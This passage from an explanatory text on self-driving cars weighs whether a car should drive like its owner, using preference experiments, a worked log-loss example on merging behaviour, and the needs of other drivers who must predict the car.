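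These experiments isolate driving style better than the crash records do, because researchers can change how a car drives and keep everything else about it the same. But they compare the car's driving with its user's rather than with human driving in general, and a defensive car can be just as humanlike as an aggressive one. The experiments also measure how much people like and trust the car, which may differ from how well they can predict it.

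Still, people's mistake about their own driving affects how well they can predict a car. Suppose a driver believes she lets others merge 90% of the time but actually does so 70% of the time. If she expects her car to drive as she does, her average log loss will be 1.10 bits for a car that copies her exactly and 0.47 bits for one that yields 90% of the time. She would find the second car easier to predict and, going by Basu and colleagues' results, would probably like it better too.

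A driving style that suits a car's owner may not suit everyone else on the road. Passengers in these studies tended to prefer defensive driving, while Waymo made its cars more assertive partly so that other drivers could predict them. A driver behind the car has never seen its owner drive, so closely matching the owner's habits doesn't help that driver predict when the car will brake.
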